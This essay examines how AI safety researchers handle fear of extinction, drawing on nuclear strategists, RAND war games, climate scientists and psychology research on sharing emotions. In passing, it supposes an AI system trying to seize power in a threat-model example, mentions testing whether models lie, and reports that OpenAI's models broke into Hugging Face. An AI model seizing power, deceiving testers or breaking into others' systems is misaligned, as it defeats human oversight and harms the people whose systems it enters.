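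LessWrong has been warier of official rules. The *New User's Guide to LessWrong* describes a culture uncommon among web forums. *Should LW have an official list of norms?* suggests that writing that culture down would help newcomers, but hesitates to declare any list binding, because the site's "True Norm" is that "with each motion, you should aim towards truth". Posts on the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for technical research, also appear on LessWrong, so its writers have many of the same readers.

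People can aim at the truth and still have strong feelings, as Yudkowsky argued in "Feeling Rational". These readers distrust feelings used in place of an argument, and they discourage this mostly with votes and comments. If a writer describes a dying child in support of a policy, someone will probably ask what the child has to do with whether the policy would work. This stops eloquent people from winning with bad arguments. It also makes things awkward for someone who only wants to say how they feel, because readers may suspect manipulation.

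### A request for posts that readers can act on

Forum users also expect posts to be useful, and they once argued openly about how far this should apply to frightening posts. Yudkowsky's post "Death with Dignity" upset some readers in 2022. After his letter in TIME the following year, an EA Forum user called tcelferact complained of using the forum less because titles such as "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky" were extremely tough emotionally. The user suspected that some people unconsciously try to make others anxious in order to feel less anxious themselves.

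tcelferact did not want anyone to censor a realistic assessment. The request was that authors ask themselves what they want readers to do with the information, and have a good answer. By that test the letter in TIME was fine. It was harrowing, but it asked readers to support particular political measures.

One commenter objected, saying they cared more about whether the forum helped people to believe true things than about its emotional climate, and wanted truth to come first wherever the two conflicted. Someone replied in agreement. Truth and emotional climate could conflict if, for example, a person discovered that the danger is greater than people think but had no idea what to do about it. Their post would be well worth reading, but would fail the test.

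The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought the forum's users already tried too hard to stay neutral. He considered despair and resignation the least useful emotions, since they lead people to wait for disaster like an animal playing dead. He thought anger and moral outrage can unite people against a threat, though he admitted that they can also encourage tribalism and violence and make it harder to think objectively. But he argued that people who forbid themselves anger are left with little besides despair. tcelferact did not object to outrage as long as the author also said what they were doing about the problem and what readers could do.

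Another user proposed separate tags for pessimistic posts that readers could act on and those they couldn't, so that overwhelmed people could hide either kind. tcelferact thought there was something wrong with letting people filter out only the bad news about AI, and worried that they would miss important information. The whole discussion was about protecting readers, and nobody asked what a distressed writer should do. Under this norm, writers who are afraid have to propose a plan when they say so, or keep the fear to themselves.

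### Speaking in probabilities

Someone in AI safety who says they are worried can expect a colleague to ask how likely they think a catastrophe is and how it would happen, which is called their threat model. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that a future AI system will try to seize power, and a 20% chance that it would succeed if it tried. Another puts the figures at 20% and 60%. Both think the overall risk is 12%, but they disagree about each step and can now argue about the evidence. If they had only said they were terrified, they might have thought they agreed.

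Probabilities also let people check their forecasts later and compare this danger with others. People without a number don't get into trouble for it, though they may look as if they haven't thought hard enough. But a number doesn't show how the person giving it feels.

### A year among nuclear strategists

In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Carol Cohn (1987) describes how technical language changed her fear of catastrophe. In the summer of 1984, she and 47 other college teachers attended a workshop on nuclear weapons. The lecturers were "defense intellectuals", civilians who moved between universities, think tanks and government and developed the theory behind American nuclear strategy. She listened for two weeks and was aghast at how calmly they discussed nuclear war. She wanted to know how they could think that way, so she accepted an offer to stay on at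 a university centre for defence technology and arms control. She spent the next year there attending lectures, talking to analysts and interviewing graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training.

She expected cold-blooded men and found many of them charming, funny and decent, but their vocabulary shocked her. A "clean bomb" released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. A "countervalue attack" meant burning cities, and dead people were usually called "collateral damage". A "surgically clean" strike was supposed to destroy only weapons and command centres, although American government estimates of the deaths it would cause ranged from 2 million to 50 million.

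Cohn then learned to talk like the people she was observing. She began with acronyms, such as "slick'ems" for submarine-launched cruise missiles, and was surprised that it was fun. Nearly everyone she observed enjoyed the words, including the women and the opponents of the arms race. The more she used them, the less frightened she was of nuclear war. She explains that she was concentrating on decoding the language, and that being good at it made her feel as if the weapons themselves were under control. The terms also described a nuclear war from the position of the people planning it, so while using them she did not think of herself as a possible victim.

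Once she knew the basics, she vowed to ask her questions in plain English, to see whether a well-informed person could take part without the jargon. However complex her questions were, the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, and it didn't seem to occur to them that she might be choosing not to speak their language. She disliked this so much that she soon gave up. When she used terms like "escalation dominance" and "subholocaust engagements" instead, they talked with her at length and in detail.

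By then, though, she could no longer say what she had come to say. The analysts had no word for peace. The nearest was "strategic stability", which referred to a balance in the numbers and types of weapons, and anyone who said "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist. She also found it hard to hold on to her concerns privately, and could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn.

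Cohn doubts that blunter words would have solved this, because the theory itself was about weapons and left people out. She quotes a magazine article about a world in which every missile carries one warhead and it takes two warheads to destroy an enemy silo. An attacker would use up two missiles for each one destroyed, so the article concludes that the aggressor "ends up worse off". By the same reasoning, if each missile carried ten warheads, one missile could destroy five others, and each side would have an incentive to strike first. Yet in the one-warhead attack, perhaps a thousand nuclear bombs would have hit the other country, and none would have hit the aggressor. The analysts she knew would not have called the human consequences unimportant, only a separate matter outside their expertise.

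### Objections and a later view from inside

Cohn was one observer at one institution, and she had no comparison group. People get used to most things, so she might also have become less frightened after a year of discussing nuclear war in plain English with people she liked. She suspects that strategists' theories mainly serve to justify decisions that governments make for other reasons. If she is right, the language may affect how strategists feel more than it affects what governments do.

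Larkin's *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (2025) partly confirms the study it revisits. Larkin first read that study as an undergraduate at a women's college, took it as a dare to master defense intellectuals' language, and became a scholar of nuclear strategy. She has since caught herself getting frustrated with outsiders who recoil from the jargon and fall silent in meetings, though she thinks recoiling is probably the most normal response.

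But Larkin is also more forgiving of the jargon. Every field has its own language, and the vast majority of people who work on nuclear weapons want to reduce the danger. She thinks they probably need to compartmentalise to some extent, to avoid spending their days in gloom. She thinks research is still needed on whether sanitised language makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons. The jargon has not removed all feeling, either. The closest thing to a fistfight she has seen among nuclear policy professionals was over civilian deaths in a "limited" nuclear war. She thinks such emotions, though uncomfortable, may guard against the most reckless policies.

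### Two war games

In the mid-1950s, mathematicians and social scientists at the RAND Corporation, the research institute where much of American nuclear strategy began, each designed a game to simulate the Cold War. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* compares the two games. The mathematicians wanted to minimise the role of human judgement, so they simplified the world heavily. The social scientists made their game realistic and let the players act freely, with room for history, culture and psychology.

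Players in the mathematicians' game used nuclear weapons several times. In one round the United States and the Soviet Union began by dropping hydrogen bombs on each other, and a third player, representing the Middle East, then occupied both. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the social scientists' game. W. P. Davison recalled in a later account that its players felt a "crushing responsibility" and sometimes found the game exhausting. People who had called for bold policies in lectures or in print usually became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

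*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the restraint to emotions that only the realistic game engaged. This is plausible, but RAND did not assign people to the games at random. The games also had different rules, and mathematicians may play differently from social scientists even under the same rules. A realistic game also gives players more information about how a nuclear war would harm them, so some may have held back out of self-interest.

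The surviving records contain no explicit moral arguments from either game, so if emotion did restrain the social scientists, it did so without anyone making a moral case for restraint. An AI safety team could perhaps get the same effect by keeping its meetings technical but rehearsing a crisis realistically enough that people feel what is at stake.

The social scientists also complained that the mathematicians had hidden judgement in the way they defined their variables, rather than eliminating it. The same complaint applies to estimates of the risk from AI. An estimate of a 12% chance of catastrophe depends on somebody's judgement of how likely each step is, even though it looks like a measurement.

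A strategist who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can stay calm without suppressing horror or relying on euphemisms. Albert Wohlstetter, one of RAND's best-known strategists, warned of a "delicate balance of terror", but a historian quoted in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* says he never really believed a nuclear catastrophe was probable.

### Climate scientists and their authority

Many people in AI safety worry that officials and other scientists will take them less seriously if they show emotion. Climate scientists have had the same worry for longer. *Keeping the heart a long way from the brain* (Head and Harada, 2017) describes how a group of Australian climate scientists handled their feelings about the future. They emphasised dispassion, suppressed painful emotions, joked, and switched off from work when they got home.

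*No one talks about it*, an article about silence on climate change in universities, lists several reasons why climate scientists held back their feelings. Scientists are expected to be rational, and climate change deniers were ready to attack. The scientists also wanted to protect themselves and their families in everyday life, and to stay optimistic enough to carry on, partly by focusing on pleasant emotions. Only some of these reasons concern authority. One scientist, quoted in *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* (2024), doubted they would be "in very good shape" if they thought about climate change all the time.

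Colleagues enforce the norm too. Another scientist said that anyone disheartened by the attacks was "no longer a climate scientist". The *Scoping review* calls this a double bind, because scientists must be stoical about hostile criticism or risk losing their professional standing.

Surveys suggest that climate change distresses many climate scientists, even if they don't say so in their work. Of 92 scientists from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, 61% said that climate change had made them feel anxiety, grief or distress, and 21% said they felt this often. About 17% said their feelings had affected decisions about having children. Separately, 43 climate scientists wrote letters about how they felt. They mentioned frustration most often, but they mentioned hope as often as concern. Scientists willing to write such a letter are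 probably more comfortable with emotion than their colleagues.

The IPCC recognises in its fifth assessment report that emotion is important in how people perceive risks and make decisions, but the report itself is unemotional (Lancaster University, 2018).

Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, report interviews from 2018 with 47 climate experts in the United States and Britain, 41 of them natural scientists. The interviews were about campaigning for policies, not showing emotion, but the fears were similar. Some scientists thought campaigning would bias their research, or appear to, and would abuse the public's trust. Others thought experts had a duty to sound the alarm, and that correcting people who misused science was a way of defending it.

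The fear of losing credibility with the public may be exaggerated. *Narratives of hope and concern?* (van Eck and van der Meer, 2025) describes an experiment in which 882 Americans each read a blog post by a fictional climate scientist, Professor Wilson. In one version he was "extremely scared", in another he was confident, and in a third he expressed no feelings. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

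| Professor Wilson's tone | His credibility | How emotionally intense the post was | Readers' sense of climate risk | Readers' willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 5.01 | 4.55 | 4.86 | 4.10 |
| Optimistic | 5.02 | 3.98 | 4.80 | 3.99 |
| Neutral | 4.86 | 3.87 | 4.76 | 4.11 |

Only the differences in emotional intensity were statistically significant. Readers found the frightened professor's post more intense, but it didn't make them more worried about the climate or more willing to act, nor did it make him less credible. Half the readers saw a version in which he also described his family's experience of a heat wave. These readers found him more credible when he was hopeful than when he was neutral (5.18 against 4.70), so a personal story told without any feeling may seem odd.

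*Emotional researchers or emotional audiences?* (2023) found, in a nationally representative survey of 2,046 people, that respondents trusted information from angry climate researchers very slightly less than information from sad or unemotional ones. A second study of 1,219 people did not replicate the effect. The respondents' own feelings mattered far more. Those who were themselves angry or sad about climate change trusted the researchers more, whatever the researchers felt.

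Van Eck and van der Meer note that scientists may be more afraid of their colleagues' judgement than of the public's, and recommend repeating the experiment with scientists as the readers. Islands Business' *‘We have emotions too’* reports on climate scientists who voiced their fears in a survey and then faced mockery and accusations that they were not objective. Several replied in a scientific journal. One, Lisa Schipper of the University of Bonn, said that no science is neutral or unbiased, and that researchers have to take steps to keep their biases from taking over.

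### Secrets

People who work on advanced AI often can't discuss their work freely. Companies have their staff sign confidentiality agreements and can dismiss or sue those who break them. To protect the public, researchers also try not to spread "infohazards", information that could do harm if widely known, such as a way to make a virus more dangerous.

Researchers under these rules can say they are frightened but may not be able to say why. Suppose an engineer watches an unreleased model do something alarming. They can tell their partner or therapist only that they had a bad day, so neither can help them judge whether the fear is reasonable. A therapist who doesn't know what happened may treat the fear itself as the problem.

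The engineer could talk to a colleague who saw the same thing, but that colleague may be their manager or just as frightened. An employer could pay for therapists cleared to hear about confidential work, though staff might hesitate to confide in someone the company chose. It is unclear how often secrecy causes this problem. It would be useful to know how much of their work staff at the UK's AI Security Institute can describe to the people treating them for stress.

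Knowing secrets can also be pleasant. Cohn felt a thrill at being in the know, and thought this was a significant part of the appeal of learning about nuclear weapons.

### When calm helps and when it misleads

Distress can spread from one person to another, as one of Hutchinson's friends found. Fear also tends to fix people's attention on the threat and on whatever promises quick relief, which makes it harder to check a proof or plan ten years of research. Sometimes it drives people away from the work. Jim Lipp of RAND calculated that hydrogen bombs used in Europe would, in the best case, kill nearly two million people. He almost threw up, and asked to leave the project. Head and Harada found that suppressing their feelings helped the Australian scientists persevere, but still concluded that people need to acknowledge and discuss painful emotions about climate change.

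But the expectation of calm, which is meant to keep technical discussion accurate, can make it less accurate. *No one talks about it* cites research by Brysse and colleagues, who found that scientists' norms of dispassion bias them towards toning down statements that might seem alarmist. If AI safety researchers do the same, officials will hear lower estimates of the danger than the researchers believe.

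Lancaster University also mentions the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's finding that people who cannot feel emotions because of a brain injury have great trouble making decisions. This is weak evidence against the norm of keeping feelings out of technical discussion, since a researcher who leaves fear out of a paper can still feel it.

I think the norms of technical discussion do little harm in a research paper or a forecast, where few readers want to know how the author feels. They do more harm when people follow them in every conversation. This is a particular risk in such a close-knit field, where dinner with friends can easily turn into another discussion of threat models.

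### How far the comparisons hold

Technical discussion can keep feelings out even among people who, like AI safety researchers, are trying to prevent a catastrophe. Cohn wanted to prevent nuclear war, but she still stopped thinking about its victims while studying strategists who developed theories for deterring and fighting it. Researchers at AI companies are more like those strategists, since they work for organisations building the technology they fear.

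A more important difference is that AI safety researchers say "extinction" and "everyone dies" all the time instead of using euphemisms, and they ask about human extinction directly in surveys. If they feel little, it is probably not because their language hides the deaths. But their everyday technical work is usually about how a model behaves, such as whether it lies in a test. A researcher can spend a week on that without thinking about people, much as Cohn did.

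Climate scientists' aim is closer to that of AI safety researchers, but their circumstances are different. Deniers have attacked them for years, and they can already see some of the damage. One set of interviews, with 16 climate scientists, took place during the 2019 Australian bushfires. AI safety researchers mostly fear something that has not happened yet, so the share of them who are distressed may not be the 61% found among IPCC scientists. Many AI safety researchers also openly try to influence governments, and have less of a tradition of neutrality to protect.

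The experiments on credibility may not carry over well to AI either. Most people have heard a lot about climate change and already have feelings about it. In the survey of 2,046 people, those who felt no sadness about climate change trusted researchers who showed no emotion more than researchers who showed sadness. A frightened AI researcher will often be talking to people who have never felt anything about the danger.

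## What happens when people do speak

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and would die as a result. Readers usually call the essay "Death with Dignity". It drew more than 500 comments and, unusually for the site, many of them were about how the essay made people feel.

### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky thought the chance of survival was so small that doubling it would take it "from 0% to 0%". Few people can stay motivated by a goal that unlikely, so he proposed that they try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity instead. This mostly meant seeing the danger and making a serious effort to prevent it.

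He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of dying, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit, as does raising it from 33% to 50%. The second increase is about 170 times as large in percentage points, but on this scale someone working against terrible odds can achieve just as much as someone with good ones.

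Yudkowsky also advised people not to go through the streets wailing about doom, though he said they could have a breakdown in their bedroom or with a trusted friend. He thought public displays would make others associate the belief with people who can't control their emotions. But he didn't want anyone to pretend that everything was fine, and thought people should discuss the danger plainly even if some listeners panicked.

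The date caused some confusion. At the end of the essay, an imaginary reader asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky replies, "Why, of course!" He then tells the reader to work out what is true. A later comment, which he and Soares endorsed, explained that only the title and that reply were jokes.

Some readers found the essay motivating. One concluded that nobody had any idea what to do and decided to try to solve alignment themselves, and another agreed that they couldn't leave the problem to the experts. Other readers were badly shaken. One cried and asked how to deal with the idea that humanity was doomed. Another felt they were going crazy when they saw how many people had voted for the essay. A third thought that "dying with dignity" meant giving up, and doubted that they would fight as hard for dignity as for a future they wanted.

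A colleague of Yudkowsky's advised people to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked for them. That is sensible, but someone who finds that an essay's attitude doesn't work for them can't undo having read it. Nobody followed up with these readers, so it is unclear how many were still upset, or still working on alignment, a year later.

### A wave of advice

Many people responded with posts about how they coped. Scammell and DivineMango (2022) collected these that month and updated the collection a year later. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish called Yudkowsky's phrase "dying with dignity" demotivating and depressing, and offered an alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player "plays to their outs" by concentrating on the few ways they could still win. Ladish thought the two phrases recommended much the same strategy, but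 the first made him picture a peaceful, terminally ill patient, and the second a player who was still trying.

Alex Turner, a researcher who posts as TurnTrout, wrote that no theorem requires a person to be glum because the expected future is horrible. Duncan Sabien suggested that people judge themselves by whether they did the best they could with what they had. By that standard, extinction would still be a tragedy, but it wouldn't make them failures. A writer called Justis compared a 2% chance of an AI apocalypse with the chances of dying in a car crash (about 1%), from an opioid overdose (1.5%) or from cancer (14%), which people live with while making ordinary plans. The comparison may comfort someone who fears their own death, but an AI apocalypse would also kill their children and everyone else they know.

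Most of these posts recommend an attitude and say fairly little about how the author feels. Even when people on LessWrong wrote about emotion, they tended to suggest something for readers to do.

Humour is another way to bring up the subject. *dying with whimsy* describes it as a healthy response to an absurd situation, but raises the concern that people who joke as if doom were nearly certain make it harder to keep working to prevent it.

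In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky explained how he copes. He gave three methods, which he expected almost nobody to be able to copy. First, he regards going mad at the end of the world as a cliché, and as an author he refuses to write himself that way. Second, he remembers that the end of the world is not about him. Third, he simply decides to stay sane, which includes not telling himself that he will do something stupid or dramatic when things get worse.

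He distinguished such behaviour from suffering. Someone who puts a hand on a hot stove will feel pain whatever they expect, and he thought some suffering might work the same way. He also acknowledged that medication might be the best remedy for someone whose brain chemistry has gone wrong. He called sanity a "skill issue" to give people hope that they could learn it, and did not mean to blame anyone who lacked it.

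Raymond Arnold, who had asked for the essay, had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about extinction and found it helpful to hear that he could choose not to. Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, thought the essay missed a different problem: people who have always found meaning in leaving a mark on the world may not be tempted to behave wildly, but may have no idea what a sane response would be if the world is going to end. Another critic said that staying sane also requires taking in unwelcome information, and that contempt for drama can become a way to avoid it.

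Yudkowsky's advice may suit people who, like Arnold, make their distress worse by dwelling on it. But frightened readers could conclude that mentioning fear is self-centred, and hide theirs.

### Hiding a feeling during a conversation

*The social consequences of expressive suppression* (Butler et al., 2003) reports two experiments on what happens when someone hides an emotion from the person they are talking to. The participants were pairs of women who had never met. According to Gross (2002), who worked on the research, both women watched an upsetting film and then discussed it. In some pairs, the researchers had secretly told one woman to hide her emotions. In others, one woman tried to think about the film in a way that made it less upsetting, or behaved naturally.

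The women whose partners hid their emotions felt less rapport, were less interested in becoming friends, and had larger rises in blood pressure than the others. Women whose partners rethought the film had no such rise. In the second experiment, the women who hid their feelings also felt worse, and their own blood pressure rose.

A later study by Butler's group, described in Penn State's textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation*, confirmed only some of this. After a 16-minute war documentary, the researchers told some women to hide all emotion from their partners. These women and their partners showed less positive emotion than the other pairs, but this time their blood pressure and other bodily signs of stress were no different. *Emotion regulation and culture* (2007) found that the social drawbacks of hiding emotion were weaker among Americans with more Asian values than among those with Western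 European values.

The women who suppressed their feelings had to hide all of them, including warmth. A safety researcher who keeps quiet about dread can still laugh at a colleague's joke and look concerned when the colleague is upset. *Suppression and expression as distinct emotion-regulation processes in daily interactions* (2018) argues that people can suppress and express emotions independently, so the researcher might suffer much less socially than the women in the laboratory did. Evidence from couples having emotional conversations provides some support for this. People who held back of their own accord were worse off socially, but their partners were not, and neither person showed more physical stress.

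Hiding a feeling also takes attention. Gross describes an experiment where people saw slides of injured men and heard information about each one. Those who had to keep a straight face later remembered less of what they had heard, even when the slides weren't very upsetting. Someone trying not to look frightened in a meeting might miss some of what is said for the same reason.

Perhaps the biggest drawback of staying silent is that nobody can help with a feeling they don't know about. *Smiling won't make you feel better* describes two studies in which people were more willing to help someone who expressed a negative emotion.

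### What sharing a feeling does

The Belgian psychologist Bernard Rimé estimates that people share 80 to 95% of their emotional experiences with someone. Most people believe that talking brings relief, and it often does for a while. But according to a 2019 review by Rimé, Bouchat and colleagues, *Intrapersonal, interpersonal and social outcomes of the social sharing of emotion*, simply describing a bad experience usually makes the person feel the emotion again.

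In Zech and Rimé's (2005) *Is talking about an emotional experience helpful?*, people who talked about an upsetting event recovered no better than people who talked about something trivial, though they said they got more out of the session. In an earlier comparison, people were no more upset by emotional events they had kept secret than by those they had told someone about.

Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, tested whether the listener's response matters. They asked 89 psychology students to each bring a friend or relative, who watched a distressing film and then talked to the student about it. The researchers had privately told each student whether to be sympathetic or neutral, and whether to suggest a more positive way of seeing the film or offer no opinion. Two days later, the friend or relative watched the film again.

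| The student's response | Suggested a more positive view | Gave no opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Friend found the film less upsetting, and felt closer and less lonely | Friend felt closer and less lonely, but found the film as upsetting as before |
| Neutral | Friend found the film less upsetting | Neither benefit |

Sympathy made people feel better for a time, but only a new way of thinking about the film reduced its effect on them. The experiment was small, with about 22 pairs in each group, but *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* found something similar. Replies that helped people reinterpret a bad experience reduced their distress, especially if they had just written about their deepest feelings, while replies that only offered emotional support did not.

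Talking may do more than Rimé thinks. *Controlling unwanted memories* reports experiments in which unpleasant memories became less intense after people told them to a listener who responded, and the effect lasted at least a week. Telling the story alone, as if to someone else, had no effect. This also suggests that the listener matters, but the listeners didn't have to offer a new interpretation.

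Rimé and colleagues report that listeners who tried to change how people saw their problem made them feel lonelier, while sympathetic listeners made them feel less lonely. This is a problem for a community whose members are quick to correct one another's reasoning. Someone who admits to being frightened may feel more alone if a friend immediately questions their timelines, even if the friend is right.

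Employers sometimes arrange psychological debriefing for staff after a shocking event. A counsellor meets people, usually within a month of the trauma, and asks them to go through what happened and how they felt. A 2002 Cochrane review of 15 trials found that a single session neither prevented post-traumatic stress disorder nor reduced distress. In one trial, with burns patients, 26% of those who had the session had the disorder 13 months later, compared with 9% of those who didn't. The debriefed patients already had worse burns, so the session may not have harmed them, but it doesn't seem to have helped. People often say they found debriefing useful, just as Rimé's participants valued talking.

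An AI company that wants to help its staff after an alarming incident should therefore probably not gather everyone and ask how they feel. But almost all of this research concerns past events or films, while someone who fears extinction will keep hearing frightening news. A conversation that brought them relief for only a day might still be worth repeating.

### Songs for the darkest night

The rationalist community has created at least one ritual for these feelings. The Secular Solstice, which Arnold started in New York in 2011, is an evening of songs and speeches held each December. The programme usually grows darker in mood, and often in lighting, before it becomes hopeful again. Scammell and DivineMango report that Clara Collier read C. S. Lewis's advice about living under the threat of the atomic bomb at the 2022 Bay Area event, which they called a "beautiful, harrowing moment".

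Secular Solstice's *Dying Outside Part 2* is a speech about Hal Finney, a computer scientist who wrote on LessWrong about learning that he had a fatal disease. The speaker officially thinks humanity's chances are fairly good, but finds the phrase "death with dignity" clarifying on the darkest night of the year. The speaker treats despair as a failure of reasoning, in which a person lets evidence change their beliefs more than it should.

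At a Solstice, people can be sad about the future together without having to start a conversation about it. Nobody seems to have studied whether they feel better afterwards. The closest research may be on public commemorations of past losses. *Kindled emotions* found that people who felt freer to express themselves at these events also had more negative emotions, while support, recognition and a sense of meaning seemed to protect people from distress. People who were already sadder may have been more willing to express it, so the finding doesn't show that speaking freely made them sad.

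Rimé and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who watched an emotional film together on one screen felt closer to their group than people who watched on separate laptops in the same room. Someone who sings about extinction in a crowd might get the same closeness without telling anyone how they feel, which may explain part of the appeal.

### Groups, coaches and therapists

Help is also available during the rest of the year. Rethink Wellbeing runs free groups in which trained peers lead one another through cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. It designed the groups for people in effective altruism and similar movements, and now wants to recruit many more people from AI safety. Its operations lead says earlier groups suggest the programme can add four to eight productive hours to a person's week.

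That would be 10–20% of a 40-hour week, which is a lot for a peer-led course. People tend to join such groups when they feel particularly bad, so many would have improved anyway. The operations lead didn't mention a comparison group, and people who have just spent weeks on a course may overestimate how much it helped. The gain is also an odd measure for people who can't stop working.

Other support is less formal. Some fellowships employ community health managers, but they have little time to seek out people who are struggling. The EA Mental Health Navigator lists about 80 therapists, coaches and other providers, and readers of Scott Alexander's blog have compiled a list of psychiatrists and therapists. One person in AI safety who had searched for a therapist didn't find the lists very helpful, and wanted one limited to clinicians who had worked with clients in the field.

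A shortage of helpers may not be the main problem. A coach who has worked with effective altruists for nearly five years has had only about a dozen enquiries from them outside conferences, and took on fewer than half of those who enquired. An online channel for the movement's coaches and therapists has 122 members. The coach thought there was a need and the capacity to meet it, but that the people who needed help weren't asking. Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead believes many of them have never heard of the services. Others may be seeing therapists outside the movement, and the coach admits to not trying very hard to find clients.

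People may also find it easier to accept support that comes through meetings about work. A commenter from another safety-critical industry recalled regular working groups where people responsible for similar problems at different companies compared notes. The groups discussed technical and operational questions, but the commenter later realised that they had also been a comfort, because nobody was struggling with a difficult problem alone. Groups like this could suit researchers who would never attend a meeting to discuss their feelings.

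### When a therapist asks for the evidence

Greenberg pointed out that the CBT exercise of weighing the evidence for a fear does little for someone who has already studied that evidence for years. The exercise works by revealing a mistake, and a person who has carefully weighed the evidence and arrived at a 25% chance of catastrophe will probably get 25% again when a therapist asks them to repeat it. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that friends who don't accept the arguments about extinction tend to suggest the same exercise.

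The exercise can also do harm. A client may feel that the therapist doesn't believe them, as "Bella" did in the psychotherapist's cases from 2023. For someone who already spends every evening reading forecasts, weighing the evidence is another round of checking. The client may also know far more about AI than the therapist and have to spend the session explaining it.

*Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* nevertheless asks for help to "anti-catastrophise", especially for newcomers. Its author says that some of the threats that worry them could become catastrophic only if many things went wrong. Suppose a disaster requires six separate failures, each with a 60% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance of all six is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. This may relieve a newcomer who has pictured the disaster vividly but never multiplied the probabilities. But the failures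 often aren't independent, because a company careless enough to make one mistake is more likely to make the others, and an experienced researcher will already have considered this.

A therapist could begin by asking how much the client has already thought about the risk. If the client has thought about it for years, the therapist can help with sleep, rest, loneliness or the feeling of never doing enough, without disputing the client's estimate of the risk.

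Friends, too, can offer a new view of extinction without arguing that it is unlikely. In Nils and Rimé's experiment, the listeners helped by suggesting a more positive view of the film. Sabien's advice to judge oneself by one's efforts doesn't depend on the odds, and the friend who reassured Hutchinson about her son's average lifespan didn't deny the danger.

### Frightened people who confide in one another

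People who confide their fear of human extinction may frighten the listener, and the fear can spread to others. Rimé and colleagues note that listeners often feel the emotion too and then tell other people what they heard. Macy would consider the distress healthy, but a listener who had deliberately avoided the subject didn't agree to feel it.

Friends can also make each other feel worse by repeatedly going over the same worries, which psychologists call co-rumination. Valentine describes something similar in frightened people who confirm one another's fears. Research, mostly on girls, has linked co-rumination both to closer friendships and to more symptoms of depression. The friends may not notice the harm, because the conversations are warm and make them feel understood. How they discuss a problem seems to matter, since girls who brooded on it together had more symptoms of depression, while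 those who reflected on it together had fewer.

Rimé and colleagues describe a study of women upset by a particular event. More than half were still talking about it three and six months later. The more a woman talked about it at one point, the more she talked about it at the next, and this correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.61 over time (1 would be a perfect match). How far she had recovered hardly predicted how much she would talk later. The researchers concluded that the way the women talked was prolonging their distress. But some people talk more than others, which would also make a woman's earlier and later answers similar.

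Two other findings in the review seem worrying for a group of frightened colleagues. People at risk of post-traumatic stress disorder who confided in others at similar risk developed worse symptoms. Americans who chose to describe their reactions on the day of the 9/11 attacks had worse mental and physical health over the next two years than those who chose not to, especially if they wrote at length. In the 9/11 study, at least, this may be because the people who were most upset were more likely to write, and to write at length.

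In AI safety, the people available to talk to are often colleagues, housemates and friends at the same time. A commenter on LessWrong, citing an article in the magazine *Asterisk*, warned that relying on one group for work, mental health support and a social life is a recipe for a cult. Even without a cult, someone who confides in a colleague may later compete with them for a grant, and someone who falls out with the group could lose their job, home and confidants all at once. A friend outside the field can't judge the latest AI model, but is less likely to be frightened by it at the same time.

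### Despair and desperate acts

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a LessWrong writer noticed more people saying that "we are in the endgame". The writer expected this feeling to spread, and feared that some people left alone with it would do something very harmful. But the writer also thought desperate measures were needed and could sometimes lead to better outcomes, and admitted having no good solution.

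Isolation could make a desperate plan more dangerous because nobody hears about it in time to object. A friend might point out that the plan would hurt innocent people and wouldn't make AI any safer. In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky argued that people who think failure is almost certain have no excuse for abandoning their ethics, because no terrible act would save the world. He conceded that some of his self-proclaimed fans might not reason that way, but still thought it better to discuss the danger openly.

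The LessWrong writer also said defeatism was widespread in AI safety. People who have given up may be more likely to stop working than to attack anyone, but nobody has measured how often despair about AI leads to violence. If colleagues start to treat despair as a sign of coming violence, people who feel hopeless will have another reason to keep quiet. Most people who say they feel hopeless need company, but if someone talks about harming themselves or others, a friend should get them professional help at once.

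### Who is likely to benefit

The research best supports confiding in one trusted person who sympathises first and later helps the speaker see the situation differently. People who have been hiding their fear have the most to gain. For those who are mainly lonely, sympathy may be enough, and the listener doesn't have to share their view of AI. People who already talk about doom every night might do better to talk about it less or to someone new.

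People who avoid the subject or feel nothing about it have much less to guide them. The experiments all started with people who had just seen or remembered something upsetting, so the results can't show whether it helps to bring up a feeling that someone has avoided or never had. A friend can say they are willing to talk and let the other person decide.

No one has followed people who expect extinction to see whether they feel better after they start talking about it. Rethink Wellbeing could find out fairly easily if its next groups had more applicants than places. It could choose at random who started at once and who waited three months, then compare the two groups before the second one began.
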